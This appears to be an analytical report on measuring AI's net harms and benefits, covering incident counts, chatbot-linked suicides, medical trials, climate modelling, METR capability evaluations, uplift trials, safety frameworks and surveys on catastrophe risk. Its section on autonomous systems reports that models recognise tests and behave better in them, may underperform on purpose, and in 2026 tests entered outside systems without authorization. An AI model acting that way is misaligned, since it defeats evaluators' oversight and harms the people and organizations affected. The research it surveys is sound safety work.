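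Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, a record at the time and 56% more than in 2023. People were also using AI far more, so the increase doesn't show by itself that AI was becoming more dangerous. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 300 million in December 2024. If every incident in both years had involved ChatGPT, the number per weekly user would have fallen by nearly half.

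The listed AI incidents involve deepfakes, facial recognition, driverless cars and chatbots. No single measure of use covers all of these, so the rising total doesn't show whether AI has become safer or more dangerous.

The totals also depend on what journalists notice. A chatbot that tells someone to eat rocks makes the news, but when a screening program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that software was involved. Incident databases also don't record benefits, such as a tumour that an AI system finds in time, so even a perfect database could not give a net figure. It can still show what kinds of harm occur, and a single well-documented case can be enough for that.

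### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports links between sycophantic AI, which reinforces users' beliefs whether or not they are true, and several severe mental-health incidents, including documented deaths. A link does not show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, and we need to know that before we can count a death among AI's harms.

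Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

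Both sets of facts could be true and still not settle what caused his death. The chatbot could have caused it despite his earlier suicidal thoughts, because a bad conversation might lead a vulnerable person to suicide. But the transcripts don't prove that it did, since some people in that state die whatever anyone tells them. Saying that the chatbot caused his death means saying that he would have lived if the conversations had gone differently, and nobody can test that.

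Courts can deal with this by asking whether a product was a substantial factor in a death and whether its maker took reasonable care, and they don't need certainty about either. But we could not tell from even 50 verdicts whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

The suicides that journalists and lawyers have documented among chatbot users are compatible with chatbots either raising or lowering the overall risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If the more than one billion people who use conversational AI every week are typical, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have talked to one shortly before. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by just 1%, they would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year.

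Chatbots could plausibly lower the risk of suicide. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% of them reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of what would have happened to them otherwise. Claims that a chatbot caused a death have the same weakness, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

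In principle, an experiment could answer the question. Researchers would give a chatbot to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, or compare a more sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one. But suicide is so rare that they would need about 18 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in the suicide rate within a year. Only the largest AI companies have that many users, and it would be hard to justify giving half of them a version that might be deadly. Smaller trials could measure distress or suicidal thoughts, which are much more common, but they would not show the effect on deaths.

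None of this excuses a company that leaves a known defect in place. Suppose a chatbot has saved a thousand people and contributed to one death through a fault that engineers could fix. They should fix it, because the lives already saved don't depend on keeping the fault.

### How researchers measure benefits

AI's benefits rarely appear in news reports or court records, so researchers have to look for them. They usually measure how much people produce, how much time they save, how much they value a product, or how healthy they are. The choice of measure can change the estimated benefit by a large factor.

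In software, for example, the size of AI's benefit depends on whether we measure coding activity, releases or downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may understate the benefit, since a lot of code goes into improving programs that people already have. But more code has no value in itself, so a firm that reports only the rise in coding activity hasn't shown a benefit.

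People often misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers for 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

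Measures of output and time capture little of what people get from a free chatbot. Someone who uses one to plan a holiday or understand a letter from the tax office pays nothing, so this use adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. Economists therefore try to measure *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. A common method is to offer people money to give up a product for a while and find the smallest amount they will accept.

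*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates how much Americans benefit from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, far more than AI companies earned from those users.

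This figure is large partly because people who gave up AI would still have to compete with classmates and colleagues who kept it. Some of the $98 may therefore reflect the disadvantage of falling behind rather than the value of the product. The method also gives more weight to a rich person's enjoyment than to a poor person's, because the rich person will ask for more money to give up the same thing.

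Medicine has better evidence because doctors are used to running controlled trials. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly divided more than 105,000 women into two groups for breast-cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored the X-rays first, then two radiologists read those with the highest risk scores and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms barely increased, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

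Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them does only harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which are found between two screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. Chance could explain the difference, but the result makes it unlikely that screening with AI was missing many dangerous tumours.

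A hospital can reasonably act on the trial's results, even though they have not yet shown that fewer women die. Radiologists saved a great deal of time and found more cancers early, and nothing the researchers measured got much worse, so the hospital does not have to weigh radiologists' time against cancer detection.

### When money counts a harm as a gain

Most uses of AI make something worse, so comparing the losses with the gains requires a common unit. Economists usually choose money, which works badly when people pay for things that leave them worse off.

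In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that some new uses of AI, such as manipulative advertising or feeds that keep people scrolling, are harmful in themselves but still raise GDP because companies earn money from them. He estimated the harm using figures from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students two kinds of question.

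On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. By the method that produced the $97 billion figure, these networks are a large benefit. But the students were also willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The students used the networks mainly because others did, and would have preferred a world without them.

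On these figures, welfare falls by $19 for every $53 of apparent value. If manipulative uses of AI added 2% to GDP, the loss of welfare would be 2% × 19/53, or about 0.72% of GDP. This is only an illustration, because the 2% is an assumption and students' feelings about TikTok may be a poor guide to what people will think of AI products. But it shows that a measure of benefit can have the wrong sign, which is a much worse error than imprecision and one that more accurate GDP statistics would not correct.

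It also casts doubt on the $97 billion, though we can't tell how much. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked only the first kind of question. If students use chatbots for their essays mainly because their classmates do, some of them might pay for everyone to stop, and researchers could easily ask them whether they would.

Money is a better unit for climate damage, which economists have long expressed as lost consumption. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. In the model, AI speeds up growth, makes other activities cleaner and helps societies adapt to a warmer world, but it also uses a lot of energy and enlarges an economy that still burns fossil fuels. The paper compares a modest AI, which affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, with a dramatic one that resembles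 a new industrial revolution.

| | Modest AI | Dramatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100 under weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gain lost to climate costs: weak policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same share if governments limit warming to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| The same share under the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

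These are projections, so they don't belong in a tally of what AI has done so far, but they are useful because they put a benefit of AI and one of its harms on the same scale, which few studies attempt. The benefit exceeds the harm in every row. The size of the net gain depends heavily on climate policy, such as a carbon tax, which is a decision about fuel rather than AI. Any estimate of AI's climate harm therefore has to include an assumption about what governments will do about carbon.

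Ye and colleagues leave out how income is distributed, so their model treats the world's income as a single total. If the owner of a data centre gains a dollar and a farmer loses one to drought, that total does not change, even though most people would say something bad had happened.

### Which sectors allow a verdict, and why they do not add up

We can judge the net effect of robotaxis and AI breast screening, at least on injuries and cancer detection. In each case, an organization introduced a known system in a known place, and someone compared the results with what people had been doing before. Much of medicine and transport could meet these conditions, and so could jobs such as customer support, where managers already count how many problems each worker solves. For companion chatbots, software development and social media, we lack a baseline, an outcome that people agree on, or both.

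Adding up verdicts from many sectors can mislead, as the environmental research shows. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies from 2010 to 2024. Of the environmental studies, 82% presented AI's effects as mostly positive. Most of the environmental studies looked at a single application, such as a smarter electricity grid, and 92% of those were positive. Only 11% of the environmental studies looked at effects on whole systems, such as people using more of something when it becomes cheaper, and just 53% of those were positive.

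Ye and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the 82%. Their figures for the modest AI imply that useful applications would save about 8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100, while computing would add about 10 billion and the larger economy about 13 billion. Studies of single applications could all be correct and still leave out the 23 billion tonnes added by computing and the larger economy.

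Adding up results across sectors can also count the same event several times. Suppose a call centre uses AI to handle more calls with fewer people. A study of productivity records a gain, a study of consumers records shorter waiting times, and a study of employment records lost jobs. The shorter waits may be part of the productivity gain, and the savings may have come from the lost jobs. Before adding these results, we would have to know how much they overlap, and we can't learn that from the separate studies.

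Counting studies instead of effects doesn't solve the problem. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 44% of the studies on human well-being presented AI as beneficial and 46% as harmful. These percentages don't show that the good and the bad roughly cancel out, because a study of a small effect counts for as much as a study of a large one, and 54% of the well-being studies were conceptual, meaning that they reported no new observations. The split also varied by subject. Studies of income and health were mostly positive, while those of inequality and social cohesion were mostly negative. The subjects researchers are optimistic about concern how much people have, and several of those they are pessimistic about concern how people share it and get along.

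That division matters because the gains and losses from AI often go to different people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Adoption in poorer countries lags far behind. Women and children suffer most from AI-generated sexual images. AI's supply chain also harms people who label data for low pay, often in poor countries, and people who live beside the mines and data centres. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that only 1% of well-being studies looked at harms of this kind, so a total based on existing research would leave out most of these people.

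Even a complete total of harms and benefits would not show who gained and who lost. A rise in a company's share price does not help a girl whose classmates are sharing a faked nude picture of her. Economists sometimes reply that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. But she would be compensated only if someone made the winners pay her and money could make up for what happened. If neither is true, adding her loss to their gain gives a total that doesn't describe what happened to any of them.

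The evidence is also uneven, and more research may not quickly correct this. The UN panel observes that AI built for one task brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution introduces it deliberately. AI is most likely to do good under these conditions, which also allow researchers to run a good study. General-purpose chatbots reach far more people, who use them for whatever they like, and hardly anyone measures the results. The best measurements therefore probably come from the places where AI works best, while the incident databases collect cases where it fails. Neither is a representative sample of AI's effects, and averaging the two would not produce one.

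## What capability evaluations show about harm that has not happened

Crash rates and hospital trials cover only what has already happened. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, or a system acting on its own does enormous damage, we will see it in the statistics only after the harm is done. Researchers who want a warning therefore run *capability evaluations*, which are tests of what AI systems can do, and infer from the results what harm the systems could cause or help someone cause.

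### From a test score to a risk

A model that scores high on questions about handling viruses puts people in more danger only if several other things are true. The model must also be able to help with real work. Its help must let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed, or the system must be able to act without a person. Someone must have a motive, materials and time, the safeguards must fail, and the result must be bad enough to matter.

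| Step | What researchers can measure | What they usually have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Task result | How often the model succeeds at set tasks | The scoring is right, and the model did its best |
| Real-world ability | Success at work that people actually need done | The test tasks resemble that work |
| Uplift to a person, or independent action by the system | How people do with and without AI; what a model does in a simulation | Volunteers resemble attackers; the model would act the same way outside the test |
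| Opportunity and intent | Past attacks, and the misuse that companies catch | How many people would try, and with what resources |
| Safeguards | How often filters and monitors stop testers | Attackers are no more skilled than testers, and nobody steals the model |
| Size of harm | Damage from earlier epidemics and cyberattacks | The next disaster would resemble the earlier ones |

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task, including a harmful one, with AI than without it. Researchers know much more about the first three rows than about the last three.

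A low score on a capability evaluation is more informative than a high one. A model that can't do the first step of a dangerous task won't manage the whole task, provided the testers got the best out of the model. If it can do that step, the evaluation still hasn't shown whether the later ones would succeed.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how people could lose control of an AI system acting on its own. The system would need to have a misaligned goal, be able to act on it, and be in an environment that lets it do so. A capability evaluation tests only the second of these conditions, what the system is able to do.

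Some companies now write out the whole argument, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does in its *Risk Report* (2026). It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for the second claim, and rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they are fairly independent. If several of them depend on how models behave in tests, and models behave better in tests than in use, those reasons could all be wrong together.

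### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability evaluation, METR's *time horizon*, concerns the first two steps. It measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, expressed as the time a skilled person needs for them. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

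METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

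*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest finding that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's original 2025 study found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every six or seven months. METR extrapolated that models would reach tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. If the current pace continued from 27 hours, models would reach 167 hours in less than ten months.

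The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any particular model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger specialists, a possible bias that remains untested.

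Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another irregularity. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would have made progress look faster while models were in that range, but it can't explain their progress since, because difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond it.

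### What the time horizon leaves out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR itself has pointed out that the time horizon the chart plots is a poor guide to whether that will happen.

The most obvious gap is reliability. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to six and three-quarter hours, but at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure comes from the curve, not observation. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths.

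Results also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in that each is self-contained and has a definite right answer. METR therefore compares a model's performance to that of a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who has worked on the project for years. Some of its newer tests do require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly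 below it.

Companies can now compare test scores with the work their own staff hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents doing research inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. On this evidence, the agents' 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

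Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers the gap much wider. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated in the style of METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are less reliable than they look, because the METR-style figures are not test results but conversions from each model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Some of the work that employees hand to an agent may also be impossible or badly explained, and if more than a fifth of it is, no model can reach 80%. Still, the companies' figures and METR's own remarks about clean tasks both indicate that anyone who reads 27 hours as a measure of ordinary work will overestimate what AI can do.

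This is not very reassuring about deliberate harm, because a criminal may be able to retry after a failure and so can use a less reliable agent than an employer can. At a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works. Retrying matters most where a failed attempt uses few resources and nobody notices it, as in some cyberattacks, and much less where each attempt uses up scarce materials. Attempts are also only partly independent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks near its horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third, so repeating an attempt helps only with the rest.

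### Validity and saturation

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. About half of the benchmarks did not clearly define what they were meant to measure, which was often something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance.

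Researchers can't avoid defining harm by measuring it. They can test whether a model writes a working program without a theory of good programs, but to test for "harmlessness" they have to decide what counts as harm. If they don't state that definition in the paper, it remains implicit in the scoring.

A higher score on a well-designed test probably means a better model, but the score may not measure how much better. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree represents the same amount of heat. Danger could rise even less evenly than ability. Suppose a harmful project has ten necessary steps and a model can help with nine of them. The model would score 90%, but its help may be useless to an attacker who can't do the tenth step alone. A small further improvement in the model could then let the attacker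 complete the project.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer be used to tell which of them is stronger. METR's previous set of tasks was nearly saturated early in 2026. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

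The new tasks have helped, but replacing a saturated test gets more expensive each time. To have two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, an evaluator would pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current pace, models' time horizon would double before most teams could finish designing the tasks.

While models still failed the easy parts of dangerous tasks, companies could argue that nobody needed to worry about the harder parts. Saturation matters for safety because companies can no longer make that argument once models pass. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but companies need other evidence to claim that it isn't.

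### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Uplift trials supply some of that evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. In summer 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks chosen to stand in for work with a virus.

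Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could account for the differences. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

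Written tests had suggested a bigger effect. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. But models of the same generation gave Hong's novices no clear advantage. One possible reason is that novices don't know what to ask or which answers to trust. Another is that practical skill takes time to learn, however good the advice is.

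The trial can't establish how dangerous AI is now. It used models from mid-2025, and companies had released better ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. It also tested beginners, and someone with scientific training might gain either more or less from the same advice. The trial is useful because it had a comparison group. Without one, Hong and colleagues could have truthfully but misleadingly reported that four people with no experience had completed the work with AI's help.

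Suppose we knew the uplift exactly. The extra harm from misuse each year would then be

added harm = *n* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (1 − *b*) × *H*,

where *n* is the number of people who try, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are their chances of success without and with AI, *b* is the share of them whom safeguards prevent from getting AI's help, and *H* is the harm from one success.

This example uses Hong's central estimate of 1.4 for the uplift and invented numbers for the rest. Suppose 50 people a year try to cause a disaster, with no safeguards in their way. AI adds one disaster every 500 years if each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without it, and one every five years if each has a one-in-100 chance. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of these people from getting help would lengthen the intervals to 5,000 years and 50 years. The uplift is the same in every case, so even after a careful trial has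 measured it, the risk remains as uncertain as the other terms. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try, although it might tempt some who would never have considered it.

Uplift trials are getting harder to run, too. METR repeated its 2025 experiment with programmers, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models do speed them up. But some programmers declined to take part, or left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to do that work without it, so the raw figures probably understate the speedup. Any study that has to withhold AI from one group will have the same problem as people come to depend on it.

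### Systems that act on their own

Uplift trials do not measure the risk that an AI system will cause harm on its own. To assess that risk, evaluators have to find out what a model tends to do when it has the chance, as well as what it can do.

The main obstacle is that AI systems can usually recognize a test. METR states that they can choose to behave better when they recognize one, and that they do. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. More realistic simulations might help, but METR is not sure that anyone can make them realistic enough. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. That would undermine the inference that a model with a low score lacks the ability, which is otherwise the strongest inference evaluators can make.

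During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies entered real outside systems without authorization. The UN panel concluded from the OpenAI case that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It considered these unusually serious cases of known faults rather than a new kind of misalignment.

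Anthropic also admitted that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It considers building evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use an open research problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, one model went beyond what the testers had authorized in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is an unusually direct measurement, but we can't apply the rate to everyday use because the testers had set the model a hacking exercise and switched off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models.

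The incidents show that a system can take harmful action outside a simulation, a possibility critics could previously dismiss as speculation. We can't tell from them how often this would happen in other settings or how much damage it would do.

### Thresholds and safeguards

AI companies use capability evaluations mainly to decide on precautions. A typical *safety framework* names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold, such as giving substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a weapon. It also describes the safeguards a company should have once a model reaches the threshold, such as filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

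Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, the policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In principle, a test result could therefore require Anthropic to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which no longer contained that unilateral commitment. One executive, whom Semafor quotes from TIME, explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This repeats the argument about less careful rivals, which every leading company can make about the others. A threshold has much less force if the company doesn't have to do anything in particular when a model crosses it.

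Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. Unlike a single trigger, a risk report can cover the safeguards and the likely attackers as well as the test score, and so include more of the steps between a capability and a harm. This approach also leaves more to the judgement of the company whose product is at stake.

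The thresholds can change. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An outsider told that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to know which version the company means.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had reached one of these thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. It told investors in a filing that the decision depended on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. Preparing before a test confirms a danger may well be wise, but the company is then acting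 on a forecast that the public has little means of checking. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But a pause in general release is narrower than a pause in development, and rivals and governments can't plan around a decision the company is free to reverse.

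### Whether testing avoids the question of good and bad

Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a computer without a theory of what is good. To that extent, capability evaluations support the measurement-first approach. But evaluators have to rank harms to decide which capabilities to test.

The leading frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives an unusually explicit standard for such a list, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Suicides caused by chatbots would not count, however many there were, because each would be a separate event, and a gradual loss of political freedom would not count either. Sudden disasters are harder to correct afterwards, which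 is a practical reason to begin with them, but that choice is still a judgement about what matters.

A defender of measurement can answer that these judgements are easy. Almost every standard that survives scrutiny condemns an engineered pandemic, so evaluators can agree to test whether AI could help someone create one, even if they disagree about everything else. That is a good reason to have the tests, but it doesn't justify treating whatever they leave out as less important, which people tend to do when only the tested harms have numbers attached.

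The more serious limitation is that capability evaluations rarely measure benefits, even though the same ability often produces both harm and benefit. If AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, it would help a student working on a vaccine as well as a would-be terrorist. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. METR's time horizon measures how much skilled work AI could do, and a higher score makes both a cure for cancer and a loss of control more plausible. The score alone therefore can't show whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit.

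Developers design capability evaluations to help companies decide what safeguards a particular model needs before release, not to judge whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit. A test that is too crude to measure total risk may still be good enough to show that a model needs stronger safeguards than its predecessor.

This reply seems right, and it explains why the tests can be useful to people who disagree about AI as a whole. It works best when a safeguard has few drawbacks. If two versions of a model are equally useful, everyone can prefer the one that gives less help to poisoners. But most safeguards do have drawbacks. A filter that refuses every question about dangerous viruses will obstruct a few attackers and a great many students, doctors and vaccine researchers. To decide how strict the filter should be, a company has to judge how much risk is acceptable and how valuable the refused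 answers would have been, and the model's score doesn't measure either.

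## How well the probability of catastrophe can be estimated

Capability evaluations don't produce a probability of existential catastrophe, so anyone who needs one has to rely on people's judgement. That estimate can matter more than everything else in deciding whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit, because the loss from extinction would be so much larger than most of the gains.

For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Suppose rapid progress prevents those 1.15 million deaths every year for 50 years, saving about 58 million lives. Suppose also that its only other effect is an added chance that AI kills all eight billion people.

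| Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved, on balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | +50 million |
| 1% | 80 million | −22 million |
| 10% | 800 million | −742 million |

The net benefit becomes negative when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.7%. Counting more benefits would raise that limit, and Bostrom's model, which counts longer lives for everyone, gives a far higher one. But offsetting a tenfold increase in the risk requires benefits about ten times as large, and published estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

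### Surveys and panels

The best-known survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), dates from October 2023. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

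Nearly half of the optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Someone can expect AI to turn out well and still think the risk is too high, so counting optimists doesn't settle whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit.

Later surveys of researchers have mostly asked about things other than the probability of catastrophe. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. That doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development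 of the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the probability could support that policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute has gathered more precise forecasts. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated how likely various dangers were and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

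The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

People who work on AI risk give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports estimates from 5% to 95% among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026.

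| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
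| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

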